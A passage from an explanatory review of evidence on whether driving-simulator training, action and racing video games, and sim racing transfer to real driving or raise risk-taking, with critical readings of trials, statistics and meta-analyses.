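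The simulator group got better at turning into the correct lane and using signals, both standard topics in driving lessons. The speed-of-processing group did not improve at either but made fewer dangerous manoeuvres. Speed-of-processing exercises train people to quickly take in information across a wide area of their vision, which is useful in almost any traffic situation, whereas signalling helps only if other drivers see the signal.

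This result conflicts with that of Casutt and colleagues, whose attention group showed no overall benefit on the road. But the exercises differed, as the Zurich group practised staying alert and reacting quickly rather than taking in several things at once. Karthaus and Falkenstein (2016), in *Functional Changes and Driving Performance in Older Drivers*, describe a larger trial by Karlene Ball and colleagues that compared three kinds of mental exercise. Over about six years, older drivers who had trained either speed of processing or reasoning had far fewer crashes than untrained drivers, but memory training made no difference. This is an apparent exception to Gobet and Sala's finding that far transfer is about zero, and it comes from desktop exercises that need no simulator.

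Lessons in real traffic also work. Karthaus and Falkenstein describe a Dortmund study in which drivers over 70 took 15 supervised drives on demanding routes. Afterwards they drove about as well as untrained middle-aged people, and the improvement was still there a year later. The weakest drivers gained the most.

### Gains that disappeared within six months

Teasdale and colleagues' own experiment gave a less encouraging result. They trained 15 people with mild cognitive impairment, a decline in memory or thinking less severe than dementia, on a 27-kilometre simulated route that each person drove five times in three weeks. When participants made a mistake, a recorded voice told them what to do, such as to check the blind spot before changing lanes.

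Errors fell from 21.6 per drive to 8.2. Six months later, 13 of the 15 drivers returned and averaged 21.8 errors, slightly more than at the start. Only one still kept to the speed limit as well as at the end of training.

The participants, who had memory problems, may have forgotten what they learned. Or they may have come to rely on the recorded voice, which the researchers switched off for the final drive, and never formed the habit of checking for themselves. A drive without the voice at the end of the third week would have separated these explanations. The study had no comparison group or road test, so it provides little information about transfer, but it does show that a low error count while a machine prompts the driver is poor evidence of learning.

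### Hazard anticipation

New drivers often fail to look where a danger could appear, such as at the front edge of a lorry parked just before a pedestrian crossing. Fisher's group at the University of Massachusetts developed RAPT (Risk Awareness and Perception Training), a program that runs on an ordinary computer and teaches drivers to check these places. Learners see photographs and overhead diagrams of a street, mark where a hidden hazard might be, and find out what they missed.

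In 2009 Anuj Pradhan, Fisher and colleagues tracked novices' eyes on real roads to test whether training with still pictures had changed where they looked. Trained drivers looked at the critical places about 64 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for untrained drivers. The skill therefore transferred to a moving car, even though the training included no practice at a steering wheel.

It is less certain that better scanning prevents crashes. In 2016 Thomas and colleagues reported on more than 5,000 newly licensed teenagers in California, some of whom had taken RAPT. Over the next year, the training had no significant effect on crashes overall. Young men who had taken it crashed about 23 percent less often than untrained young men, but young women did not benefit. *Safety Benefits of teenSMART Driver Training* (2020), a report hosted by the vendor of the commercial programme it covers,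 calls these results encouraging and suggests that broader training could achieve more. But a benefit for one sex, without a clear effect overall, could be due to chance, so another trial would have to confirm it.

### A crash trial with too few drivers

In a trial of 215 novice teenage drivers, Brendan Campbell and colleagues found no significant difference in crashes or driving offences between those who trained in a simulator and those who did not, according to *An Integrative Review on Teen Distracted Driving for Model Program Development* (Classen, Winter and colleagues, 2019).

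The trial was too small to settle the question. A pilot study by another group, *Pilot Evaluation of the Short-term Effect of Driving Simulation*, gives an idea of how often new drivers crash. Within 18 months, about four of 19 untrained teenagers (21.1 percent) had an accident, compared with about one of 16 who had trained in a simulator (6.2 percent). The difference was not significant.

Suppose that 20 percent of untrained drivers crash during a trial, and that training reduces this to 12 percent, the same 40 percent reduction that FOCAL+ achieved on its combined measure. With 107 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

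√(0.20 × 0.80 / 107 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 107) = 0.050.

A trial with 215 participants would detect the benefit only about 36 percent of the time, because the true difference of 0.08 is 1.6 standard errors and a significant result requires 1.96. An 80 percent chance of detecting it would require roughly 650 participants, or about 1,400 if only 10 percent of untrained drivers crashed. With 215, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a fall in the crash rate from 20 to 7 percent.

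Campbell's team had hoped to recruit 300 students from three high schools, according to the grant record, EMSC Innovation and Improvement Center's *Connecticut — Targeted Issue* (2008). Under the same assumptions, even 300 students would have given the team slightly less than a 50 percent chance of detecting a 40 percent reduction. The result is evidence against a very large benefit, but it is consistent with either a smaller, useful benefit or none.

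### Returning to driving after a stroke

People who have had a stroke often have to pass an assessment before they can drive again. *Effect of simulator training on driving after stroke* (Akinwuntan, De Weerdt and colleagues, 2005) describes a Belgian trial that randomly assigned 83 patients to one of two kinds of training, each lasting 15 hours over five weeks. One group trained in a simulator built into a full-size car, and the other did tasks such as reading maps, memorising numbers and matching road signs to pictures of traffic.

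Both groups drove better on the road immediately after training, with no significant difference between them. But at the official assessment about six months after the stroke, 73 percent of the simulator group passed, compared with 42 percent of the other group.

The difference in pass rates is large, but only 52 of the original 83 patients took that assessment. In the simulator group, 19 of 26 passed, compared with 11 of 26 in the other group. If every missing patient had failed, the pass rates would have been 45 and 27 percent, and the difference would no longer have been significant (p ≈ 0.08). Akinwuntan and colleagues acknowledge that the dropouts may have affected their findings and that patients at this stage often recover without any training.

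The result also depends on how the data are analysed. The difference was significant when the researchers divided patients into those who passed and those who failed, but not when they used the three official categories of fit, temporarily unfit and unfit, or when they compared scores on the road test. Devos, Akinwuntan and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the same trial in *Comparison of the effect of two driving retraining programs on on-road performance*, using all the repeated measurements, and found that the simulator group had better road scores. The advantage was mainly in anticipating and noticing signs, visual behaviour, interacting with traffic and turning left.

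Cochrane's *Driving rehabilitation for stroke*, a 2014 review of four trials with 245 patients, found too little evidence to say whether any such training improves driving after a stroke. For the Belgian trial, it estimated an advantage of 15 points on the road test after six months, with a confidence interval from about −5 to 35. (The online summary omits the minus sign, which makes the result look significant.) The review's conclusion seems reasonable, although the skills that Devos and colleagues identified are the ones a simulator should be best at teaching.

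### Overconfidence

Training can make people believe they are better drivers than they are. In 1996 the Swedish researcher Nils Petter Gregersen gave 53 learners half an hour of practice at emergency braking and avoidance in a real car. He trained one group to do the manoeuvre as skilfully as possible, while the other practised it in a way that showed them how limited and unpredictable their control was. When he tested them a week later, the first group rated their skill more highly than the second group did but performed no better. A driver who overestimates their ability to recover from a skid sees less reason to slow down on ice.

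Gregersen did not use a simulator, so his experiment shows only that skills training can have this effect. Simulators could make it worse, since learners can skid many times without being frightened or hurt. Karthaus and Falkenstein warn that simulator driving can feel like play, which may encourage people to take risks. Trials of simulator training provide little evidence either way. Casutt and colleagues, for example, measured their participants' mood and motivation, but not how confident they became.

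### Misjudged speed and braking

In a real car, drivers feel the seat belt press against them when they brake, and they judge speed partly from the scenery passing at the edges of their vision. A simulator that does not move cannot reproduce the force of braking, and one with a single screen shows little of the scenery to the sides. Drivers in such simulators tend to misjudge their speed and brake later and harder than they would in a car.

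A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour needs 32 metres to stop if it slows at a gentle 3 metres per second squared, but 16 metres if it slows at 6. A learner who got used to the harder stop in a simulator would start braking 16 metres later, which might be dangerous on a wet road. The learner would probably lose the habit quickly in a real car, because stopping that hard is unpleasant.

The trials above can't show whether learners take this habit to the road. Casutt and colleagues told their driving instructor to judge observation and decisions and to ignore car handling. One of the seven sub-scores, lane behaviour, did include keeping the car in position on straights and in bends, and the untrained group improved more on it than the trained groups did. That might be negative transfer, but it was only one sub-score, and the researchers had no firm explanation for the result.

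A narrow screen also limits what people can practise. The screen in Teasdale and colleagues' simulator covered 40 degrees, so they left out turns at junctions, although turning across traffic is one of the manoeuvres older drivers find hardest.

### Features of the training that worked

The clearest gains came from programmes that taught one observable habit and gave drivers feedback, either as soon as they neglected the habit or afterwards by showing them what they had missed. FOCAL+, the junction training and the mirror training all did this, and in each, a comparison group that used the simulator without such feedback did not improve. This fits Thorndike and Woodworth's idea of identical elements.

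Realistic equipment seems to matter less. RAPT used only still pictures and changed where novices looked on real roads, while the Belgian stroke patients trained in a full-size car body and their results remain uncertain. Realism probably matters more for skills that depend on how the car feels, such as braking, but these trials did not test those skills.

Part of the pattern may come from how the researchers measured success. A change in one habit is easier to detect than a change in an overall driving score, and far easier than a change in crashes. Casutt and colleagues' broad training might have looked more successful if they had taught and measured only mirror checks. Feedback also does not guarantee lasting change, as the drivers with mild cognitive impairment showed.

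None of these trials recorded how many hours of road practice the simulator saved, so researchers cannot calculate the transfer ratio they use for flight trainers. The Cochrane review found no randomised trials of on-road lessons after a stroke, so patients and clinics have no direct comparison between an hour in the simulator and an hour in a car with an instructor.

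## What skills carry over from video games and sim racing

Most people who practise driving on a screen do so in a game, without an instructor or an alarm to alert them when they look away from the road. Enthusiasts claim that action games sharpen attention and hand-eye control in general, that driving games improve control of a car, and that sim racing, which means competing in realistic racing simulators, prepares people for motorsport. Researchers have tested the claims about attention and car control almost entirely on screens. Results from real tracks support the claim about motorsport, but they come from a few hand-picked drivers.

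### Action games and steering control

In *Playing Action Video Games Improves Visuomotor Control*, Li, Chen and Chen (2016) compared 12 men who played action games for at least five hours a week with 12 who hardly played them. Each man used a steering wheel to keep a simulated car in the middle of a straight lane at 54 kilometres an hour while gusts of wind pushed it off course. The gamers typically strayed 1.34 metres from the centre, compared with 3.15 metres for the non-gamers. A car 3.15 metres off centre is mostly in the next lane, so the gusts must have been severe.

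People who steer well may enjoy games more, so the researchers also trained non-gamers, assigning each to play either an action game or a slower game for ten hours. Before, during and after the training, everyone used a joystick to keep a drifting red dot at the centre of a screen.

| Game | Players | Change in error after 5 hours | After 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Kart (driving) | 6 | −13% | −19% |
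| Roller Coaster Tycoon III | 6 | not significant | not significant |
| Unreal Tournament 2004 (shooting) | 8 | −17% | −21% |
| The Sims 2 | 8 | not significant | not significant |

Five of the six Mario Kart players returned two to four months later and had kept their improvement.

To find out what had changed, Li and colleagues fitted a standard engineering model of how people control machines. Leaving out the lag of the muscles and joystick, the model gives a person's correction at time t as

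K × [e(t − τ) + T × e′(t − τ)].

Here e is the error on the screen, e′ is its rate of change, τ is the reaction time, K is the strength of the response, and T is how far ahead the person anticipates the dot's movement. Ten hours of Mario Kart raised K by 43 percent, so the players corrected errors more strongly, but it had no significant effect on τ or T. The shooting game raised K by 69 percent and also improved anticipation, though the players' movements became less stable.

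Correcting harder helped with the red dot but may not help in a car, because the right amount of steering depends on the vehicle and its speed. As long as the tyres grip, the same wheel angle produces four times as much sideways acceleration at 100 kilometres an hour as at 50.

In a further experiment, 40 minutes of practice with the dot improved people's lane-keeping in the simulator. Li and colleagues conclude that action games could help train drivers and recommend driving games for novices and shooting games for experienced drivers. This advice goes well beyond their evidence, because only four of the 28 people they trained on games had a driving licence and they tested none of them in a car.

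Van Leeuwen, de Groot and colleagues (2017), in *Differences between racing and non-racing drivers*, gave racing drivers and men from a university campus a very similar tracking task, with a mouse instead of a joystick. The racing drivers' average error was 0.222 and the other men's was 0.178, which was not a statistically significant difference. If international racing drivers are no better than other people at keeping a dot in place, getting better at it may be weak evidence of better car control. However, only six racing drivers had usable results, so the comparison could have missed a modest advantage.

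### The dispute over general benefits

Many experiments have tested whether action games improve attention and perception, and the main reviews of them disagree. *Effects of Action Video Game Play on Cognitive Skills* (Bediou, Rodgers and colleagues, 2023) pooled 28 training studies in which the comparison group also did some activity. Action games improved cognitive skills by 0.30 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.50). With an effect of 0.30, the average trained person would score better than about 62 percent of the comparison group.

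By contrast, Gobet and Sala's estimate for adults fell from 0.08 to about zero after they corrected for publication bias and weak comparison groups. An earlier analysis from the same group, *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (2017), also found small or null effects and no evidence that playing games improves cognitive ability.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as an action game. Bediou and colleagues include only shooting games, and argue that the sceptics' broader category mixes in games that demand less attention. The sceptics reply that little real difference between types of game remains once researchers allow for chance variation between small studies. The more favourable review discloses that Daphne Bavelier, who co-wrote it, founded and advises a company called Akili Interactive.

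The newest large review, which covers 133 studies and 14,245 people, falls between them. Petrova (2026) reports in *Video games might offer a small boost to memory and mental skills* that controlled trials showed a minor overall benefit. Memory was the only specific skill that clearly improved, and the type of game made no significant difference. Better memory is probably less useful to a driver than noticing a cyclist at the edge of the windscreen.

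None of this settles much about driving. The favourable review excludes driving games and cites an earlier analysis in which training with shooting games had almost no effect on motor skills (0.07 standard deviations). Bavelier and Green (2024), in *Learning and Transfer*, propose that action games improve control of attention, which then helps players learn new tasks faster. If this applies to driving, gamers should need fewer lessons to pass a driving test. Researchers could check that directly, but scores on laboratory tasks can't replace such a check.

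### Gamers in driving simulators

Studies in driving simulators come closer to real driving. Tang, Elder and Rudisill (2024), in *Video gaming and its impact on driving simulation performance*, studied 40 licensed student drivers who had joined a trial of cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis. Before receiving any treatment, each student drove for about ten minutes through a city, farmland, a school zone and a housing area in a simulator with one screen, a steering wheel and pedals. Eleven students played video games for more than ten hours a week, and the other 29 played less.

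The heavy gamers spent about 4 percentage points less of the drive outside their lane than the others did. The groups did not differ significantly on the other five measures: total driving time, speeding, signalling, time to the first collision and time to the first violation. The heavy gamers' estimated risk of a first collision at any given moment was 0.63 times that of the others, but the confidence interval ran from 0.18 to 2.18, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit or a large harm.

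With six independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about one in four. But the lane-keeping result is probably not a fluke, because the estimate is about three times its stated uncertainty and is consistent with what Li and colleagues found. Its cause is harder to determine because Tang and colleagues did not ask what kind of games people played, so someone who spent 11 hours a week on phone puzzles counted as a heavy gamer.

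Gamers may also have done better because they were used to the equipment. Drivers in this simulator could tell that the car was turning only from the moving picture on a single screen. Someone who has played driving games already knows roughly how far to turn a wheel with so little feedback, while an equally good driver without that experience has to learn it during the drive and drifts out of the lane in the process. The drive, which served as the practice session for the cannabidiol trial, lasted ten minutes and left little time to catch up.

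The same problem affects research on other skills. *Psychomotor Performance in Esports Players* (2026) found that regular players of the game League of Legends took about 117 milliseconds less than other people to click each target with the right hand. The researchers had not measured how familiar people were with a mouse, so they could not separate the effect of the game from that of ordinary computer use. The players were also faster with the left hand, which suggests that their advantage did not come only from practising a right-hand movement. However, knowing how a cursor responds to a mouse would help either hand.

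Training studies also have this weakness if they test people on the equipment they practised with. In *Effects of Cognitive, Simulator, and Real-World Training on Novice Driver Gaze Behaviour* (2026), novices who trained in a game-based simulator later made fewer lane-keeping and signalling errors, but they were tested in a simulator. A fairer comparison would let everyone practise until their scores stopped improving, or test them in a car.

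### What a racing simulator can teach

Sim racing is a better candidate for transfer because it shares more with the real sport, including the circuits and the goal of setting the fastest lap. *Physiological responses of race car drivers in authentic and simulated motor-racing* (Holland, Davis and Ferguson, 2025) reports that professional teams have used simulators for more than 30 years, partly because track testing is expensive and some series restrict it.

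One thing a driver can learn this way is the racing line, the path that allows the highest speed through a bend. For a given grip, the sideways acceleration v²/R has a fixed maximum, so the possible speed rises with the square root of the path's radius R. Drivers therefore start a bend at the outside edge of the track, touch the inside edge halfway round and run out to the outside again. For a right-angled bend with an inside radius r on a track of width w, the widest such arc has a radius of

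R = r + 3.41w.

If a bend has an inside radius of 30 metres and the track is 10 metres wide, the racing line has a radius of about 64 metres, compared with 35 for the middle of the track. With a maximum sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, the car can take the bend at 91 kilometres an hour instead of 67. This advantage comes from the shape of the track, so it should carry over to the real circuit if the simulated one has the same shape.

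Braking points carry over less reliably because they also depend on grip. Slowing from 200 to 91 kilometres an hour takes 102 metres at a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared. If the real tyres allow 10 percent less deceleration, it takes 113 metres, and a driver who brakes at the simulator's braking point will reach the bend at 107 kilometres an hour. This is the dynamics gap as it affects human drivers. The driver knows roughly where to brake but has to adjust the exact point in the real car.

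A simulator is also the only practical place to rehearse some parts of a race. *An ecological and embodied approach for training the racecar driver* notes that a typical Formula 1 weekend has only three one-hour practice sessions. Drivers can use these to find braking points and adapt to tyre wear, but not to practise overtaking, defending a position or starting a race. Simulators also save time. Changing one setting on a real car can take more than 20 minutes, according to UniSC's *How Formula 1 drivers memorise race tracks*, but it takes seconds in a simulator.

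### What fast drivers do differently

Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied how racing drivers differ from other drivers. Seven drivers from international series such as Formula 3 and ten men from a Dutch university drove four ten-minute sessions in a simulator built into a real racing car's chassis. None of them had driven the circuit, Mallory Park in England, before.

The racing drivers were faster than the other men, steered more actively and followed a better line. The other men mostly looked at the tangent point, where the inside edge of the bend appears to change direction, while the racing drivers' gaze varied more and they turned their heads further into the bends. Reaction times were similar, though, at 432 milliseconds for the racing drivers and 440 for the others. The racing drivers stood out for their skill at the task itself, as Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements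 would predict.

The seven racing drivers' advantage in the simulator could come partly from familiarity with the equipment. All seven had used racing simulators before, compared with one of the ten other men, and they played racing games for an average of 3.3 hours a week, compared with 0.2. Their advantage is therefore not clear evidence that skill carries over between real racing and simulators.

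Successful sim racers may learn some habits that are useful only in a simulator. *Less Is More* (Joyce, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) tracked the eyes of visitors to a sim racing convention as they drove a simulated lap of Brands Hatch. The study compared the fastest 22 of 88 people, who averaged 87.0 seconds, with the slowest 22, who averaged 96.5. The faster group spent relatively less of their attention on the track and more on displays of information such as speed, tyre temperature and lap time.

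Joyce and colleagues suggest that skilled sim racers need less attention for the road and can use the rest to gather information, which would be useful in any car. But the displays may also replace information that a racing driver gets from the car's movement, and a real cockpit does not show those numbers over the road. Sim racers using a single 55-inch monitor also have little reason to turn their heads into a bend, as the racing drivers in the Dutch study did.

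The equipment settings that give the fastest simulated laps may not be the most realistic. In *Force feedback drives sim racing performance*, 59 experienced sim racers drove faster laps when the steering wheel pushed back with medium force than with strong force or none. A sim racer can choose the medium setting, but in a real car the tyres and suspension determine how heavy the steering is.

### G-forces, heat and fear

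A driver in a real racing car can feel a slide begin, as a sideways push or slight rotation, before the view through the windscreen changes much. A sim racer at a desk has to detect it from the picture, the sound and the steering wheel. Max Verstappen, a Formula 1 champion who also races in simulators, called g-forces the biggest difference between real and simulated racing, according to Box This Lap's *Does Sim Racing Teach You to Drive Differently?* (2026). His often-quoted remark that sim racing can be "90, 95%" similar referred to a wider range of things, including car set-up, strategy and decision-making.

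Holland and colleagues measured the physical difference. They monitored five professional drivers during an hour of a real race at Watkins Glen in New York State, and during an hour alone on the same circuit in a simulator. The drivers wore full racing suits both times. The researchers heated the simulator room to 38 degrees Celsius, slightly below the 41 degrees in the real cockpit. These are the averages for the last 50 minutes:

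| Measure | Real race | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 159 | 112 |
| Core temperature (°C) | 38.5 | 37.4 |
| Breaths per minute | 34.8 | 21.7 |

The simulator's wheel and pedals took about as much force to operate as a real car's, so the researchers attribute the higher core temperature mainly to the muscle work of resisting g-forces, but also to stress and competition. The experiment cannot separate these causes, because the simulated drive had no opponents, danger or result to race for.

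Simulator practice does not prepare a driver to judge a braking point while hot, tired and at 85 percent of maximum heart rate, though a driver can learn the order of the corners perfectly well while calm. Simulators also let drivers look for the limit of grip by repeatedly going past it, braking later on each lap until the car runs off and then restarting. On a real track this would soon wreck a car, so drivers have to approach the limit from below.

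### Real lap times after simulator practice

The obvious test is to give only some drivers simulator practice, then time them all on a real track. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. In 2023, Ziv wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether simulator performance transfers well to the racetrack. Box This Lap still found no public evidence in 2026 that could settle whether the fastest technique in a simulator is also the fastest in the real car.

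Researchers have instead studied simulated driving in increasing detail. *Optimizing sim racing performance using machine learning* analysed 1,180 simulated laps by 135 people. Steering angle, distance from the ideal line and how long the driver kept braking while turning into a bend were among the best predictors of lap time. In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load, expertise, confidence, and trust* (2024), 41 ordinary drivers learned track driving from an AI coach in a simulator with a full cabin and a moving platform. They drove an accurate copy of a Californian circuit but did not go on to drive the real one.

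Researchers have tested transfer to real driving more directly with software than with sim racers. In tests by Chisari and colleagues, two control policies for a model car were equally fast in simulation but not on the real track. Nobody knows whether two equally fast sim racers would also differ in speed in a real car.

### GT Academy

The best-known evidence that gamers can race comes from GT Academy, a competition that Nissan and Sony ran from 2008 to 2016. Players set lap times in the game Gran Turismo, and the fastest went on to further rounds and a training camp where they drove real cars. About 25,000 people entered the first competition, which Lucas Ordóñez of Spain won. About 90,000 entered in 2011, when Jann Mardenborough, a British teenager, won. In 2013 the two men shared a car that finished third in its class at the Le Mans 24-hour race.

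Nissan gave winners months of training and smaller races in real cars so that they could earn an international racing licence before entering a major race. Mardenborough had about half a year between winning the competition and his first major race, and had also driven karts as a boy.

Selection on this scale could produce excellent drivers even if the game taught them nothing. Suppose that among 90,000 entrants, game scores correlate at only 0.3 with natural ability in a real car, and both are normally distributed. The 12 best players would average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean in the game, and therefore about 0.3 × 3.9 = 1.2 above it in real ability. If judges then tested those 12 in real cars and chose the best, the winner would be about 2.7 standard deviations above the average entrant, or roughly the best 1 in 300. Any gains from the months of training would be additional.

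However, even talented drivers have to learn where to brake. The racing drivers in the Dutch study had an average of more than eight years' experience in cars and karts, while GT Academy's winners reached a high level with far less. The game probably gave them a useful start in racing lines and racecraft, but measuring its effect would require comparing them with equally talented people who received the same training and had never played it.

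Motorsport Week reports that Chris Lulham, a leading sim racer, won five of six races in a British sports-car series in 2024. Like the earlier successes, his wins show that a top sim racer can become a fast racing driver, but not how often this happens, because nobody has counted the sim racers who tried a real car and were slow.

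## Whether racing games make people drive more dangerously

Gran Turismo rewards fast, clean laps, but in other racing games, such as Burnout and Need for Speed, players race through city streets and win by speeding, driving on the pavement and crashing into other cars. Some psychologists believe that such games make people take more risks in real traffic, and they call this the racing-game effect.

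Individual crashes can't show whether racing games make people drive more dangerously. The Las Vegas Sun describes a crash in which an 18-year-old Canadian student hit a taxi at about 90 miles an hour and killed its driver. The student had a racing game in his Mercedes, but police could not confirm that he had played it before setting off. Many young men own such games, so finding one in a young man's car is weak evidence of a link.

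### How a game could change someone's driving

The simplest explanation for why racing games might make people drive more dangerously is that the games reward dangerous driving. A player who earns points for ramming a rival will probably do it again, much as a driving policy with a badly designed reward learns to accept crashes. But players know they are in a game, so psychologists have mostly looked for less direct ways that games could affect real driving.

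Racing games may encourage dangerous driving through priming, in which an experience makes related thoughts come to mind more easily. After half an hour of reckless driving in a game, a driver stuck behind a lorry may think of overtaking sooner. Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2009) put more weight on self-perception in *The Racing-Game Effect*. Unlike someone watching a car chase, a player repeatedly chooses to drive recklessly, and may come to see themselves as a reckless driver.

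Stollberg and Lange (2020), in *The effects of video racing games on risk-taking*, draw on an older theory by Wilde that drivers compare the risk they perceive with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their driving until the two match. A game could therefore make people drive faster by raising the risk they accept, for example if it leads them to see themselves as reckless. It could also do so by lowering the risk they perceive, for example if it leads them to overestimate their skill.

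### The Vienna Risk-Taking Test

Almost all the experiments use the same outcome measure, the Vienna Risk-Taking Test. Participants watch 15 to 24 video clips that show, from the driver's point of view, situations such as overtaking or approaching a railway crossing that has started to close. They watch each clip once to the end, then watch it again and press a key when they would abandon the manoeuvre. Their score is the average number of seconds they wait, and a longer wait counts as a greater willingness to take risks.

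In HealthDay's *Video Racing Games Linked to Risky Road Behavior* (2007), Fischer describes the test as part of the assessment that German drivers take to regain a lost licence. Fischer and colleagues also cite a 2005 study in which the test was 89 percent accurate at distinguishing accident-free drivers from those with several accidents.

The study compared two extreme groups and left out the many drivers in between, which made the groups easier to tell apart. In one of Fischer's own experiments, with 56 people, test scores were unrelated to accident history. This is weak evidence against the test, because few people in so small a group are likely to have had several accidents. The basic objection to the test is that participants sit in front of a screen and press a single key, without real pressures such as being late for work and without any risk of injury.

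A longer wait may also mean either that someone accepts more danger or that they think a skilled driver could still complete the manoeuvre safely. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, which in Wilde's terms are a higher accepted risk and a lower perceived risk.

### The first studies

In 2007, Peter Fischer and colleagues reported evidence from a survey and two experiments that racing games make people drive more dangerously. In the survey, people aged 16 to 24 who played racing games more often reported more accidents and more competitive driving. The associations were strongest among men.

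In the first experiment, 83 volunteers played either a racing game (Burnout, Midnight Racer or Need for Speed) or a neutral one such as FIFA 2005, according to Tom's Hardware's *Studies show racing games promote risky driving*. After 20 minutes, they defined words that have both a risky and a harmless meaning. "Kick", for example, can mean kicking a football or the thrill of driving fast. The racing-game players gave more of the risky meanings and felt more aroused, but their general mood was no different. This supports priming, but defining words is very different from driving.

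In the second experiment, which used the Vienna test, men who had played a racing game waited longer to abandon the manoeuvres than men who had played a neutral game. The comparison games this time included Medal of Honor, a shooting game, which makes it less likely that any aggressive game would have the same effect.

### Four more experiments

The 2009 paper describes four more experiments, all using the Vienna test. In the table, d is the difference, in standard deviations, between the players of reckless racing games and the comparison groups.

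| People analysed | When they took the test | Players of reckless games (seconds) | Comparison groups (seconds) | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Next day | 6.99 | Tetris 6.33 | 0.59 |
| 31 | At once, or after 15 minutes | 7.13 at once, 7.66 after the delay | Neutral games 6.60 | 0.80 |
| 55 | At once | 6.95 | Formula 1 games 5.88, neutral games 6.06 | 0.74 |
| 56 | At once | 6.93 | Watching reckless games 6.08, playing neutral games 5.98, watching neutral games 6.01 | 0.73 |

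Across the two larger experiments, only people who had played games that reward traffic violations took more risks. People who had played Formula 1 games, in which players win by driving fast without crashing, took no more risks than people who had played neutral games. People who had only watched someone else play a reckless game took no more risks either.

These comparisons count against some simpler explanations, including excitement alone. The Formula 1 games were about as arousing as the street-racing games, and they also involved speed and competition. People who watched a reckless game had almost the same average systolic blood pressure as those who played one (126 compared with 129, and under 120 for the neutral games), but the watchers' test scores did not rise. The evidence on watching is weaker than the evidence on Formula 1 games because the direct comparison between players and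 watchers narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

The evidence that self-perception explains the effect is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Players of reckless games rated themselves as more reckless drivers in all three experiments that measured this. These ratings accounted for part of the effect in one experiment, only marginally in another, and not in the last (p = 0.62). Fischer and colleagues attribute the last result to a shortened questionnaire, which is reasonable because its three items correlated only weakly with each other.

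But in the same experiment, players of the reckless games rated their own recklessness at 4.74 on a scale from 0 to 10, while people who had played or watched neutral games rated theirs at about 3.1. People who had only watched the reckless games averaged 4.10, closer to the players than to the neutral groups. If a reckless self-image causes risk-taking, these watchers should have taken noticeably more risks than the neutral groups, but they did not.

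The order of the measurements is also a problem. In at least two of the experiments, people rated themselves after taking the Vienna test. Someone who has just let a dozen dangerous manoeuvres run on may conclude that they are a reckless driver, in which case the test affects their self-image rather than the reverse.

### Whether participants were still playing

After 20 minutes of winning a game by taking risks, participants may treat traffic on another screen as another game. If so, the experiments have found carry-over between two screen tasks, not an effect on real driving. Participants may also guess what the researchers expect. The researchers excluded one person from the third experiment for this reason.

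Fischer and colleagues designed the next-day experiment to address this. Participants played Burnout or Tetris for half an hour, then went to a different laboratory about 24 hours later, believing they were testing road-safety software for an unrelated study. The Burnout players still waited 0.66 seconds longer than the Tetris players.

The design is good, but the result is the weakest of the four. An ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.10. The researchers got a p-value below 0.05 by using a one-sided test, arguing that their earlier work had predicted the direction of the effect. With 34 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for d runs from roughly −0.1 to 1.3, so the data are compatible with no lasting effect or with a very large one. The evidence for an effect that lasts 15 minutes is somewhat better. That would be long enough to get into a car and drive some distance,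 and the researchers suggest restricting racing-game machines at motorway snack bars.

In unpublished work from 2006, Vorderer and Klimmt used a driving simulator test, which at least involves driving, and found only a hint of an effect, under particular circumstances. They concluded that racing games do not substantially harm road safety. Fischer and colleagues reply that a simulator does not necessarily measure how much risk a person will tolerate, whereas the Vienna test is designed to. This is true, but it does little to support the claim that racing games make people drive more dangerously on roads. If games changed people's answers on a risk test but not their driving, there would be little reason to worry about them.

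*Driving is not a game* (Stinchcombe, Kadulina and colleagues, 2017) reported two simulator experiments in which video-game experience was associated with more risk-taking among young drivers. But the researchers asked people about their past gaming instead of assigning them to play, so the gamers may have been bolder to begin with. The gamers may also have treated the simulator as a game. Tang and colleagues found no significant difference in speeding between heavy gamers and other students, though they tested only 11 heavy gamers.

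### Which feature of the game matters

In *Effects of the Contextual Variables of Racing Games on Risky Driving Behavior*, Deng, Chan and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effects of violence, competition and rule-breaking. One experiment compared a racing game with poker to study violence, another compared high and low levels of competition, and a third compared a game that rewarded breaking rules with one that penalised it. All three used the Vienna test. The researchers report that violence, competition and rewards for rule-breaking increased risk-taking and that penalties reduced it. They suggest grading racing games by these features.

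The result for rewards agrees with Fischer's, but the result for competition fits less well, because Formula 1 games are competitive and had no effect in Fischer's experiment. An earlier experiment by Deng conflicts more directly with Fischer's. Reuters Health reports that 40 students, mostly men, played either computer solitaire or a circuit-racing game with time trials similar to Formula 1, then took the Vienna test after a five-minute break. According to Stollberg and Lange, the racing group took more risks.

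One of these results could be due to chance, because few people took part. The comparison games also differed, and solitaire may make people more cautious than usual. It's too early to tell parents that circuit-racing games are harmless and street-racing games are not.

Comparing rewards with penalties raises a similar problem. If players of the rewarding game wait 7 seconds and players of the penalising game wait 6, the rewards may have made people reckless or the penalties may have made them careful. Researchers would need a comparison group that played neither game to tell which. This matters because a game that makes people more careful would be worth giving to learner drivers.

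### Stollberg and Lange's three-day experiment

Stollberg and Lange ran a larger experiment with 120 people, most of them students at the University of Regensburg. Half played three games that reward dangerous driving: Need for Speed: Hot Pursuit, Blur and MotorStorm: Pacific Rift. The other half played Shift 2 Unleashed, Formula 1 2010 and Gran Turismo 5, in which collisions damage the player's car and affect how it drives. Everyone played one game for 25 minutes on each of three consecutive days and rated each experience. After the last game, they took the Vienna test.

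Players of the reckless games waited 0.66 seconds longer on average (p = 0.037), with a confidence interval from about 0.04 to 1.28 seconds. The difference is about 0.42 standard deviations, little more than half the size of most of Fischer's estimates. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the effect but suggests that it is smaller, though the wide interval means the estimate is imprecise.

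The researchers then asked which part of the playing experience was responsible. Their model splits the total effect into a direct part and seven indirect parts, each of which passes through one aspect of the experience:

total = direct + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₇b₇.

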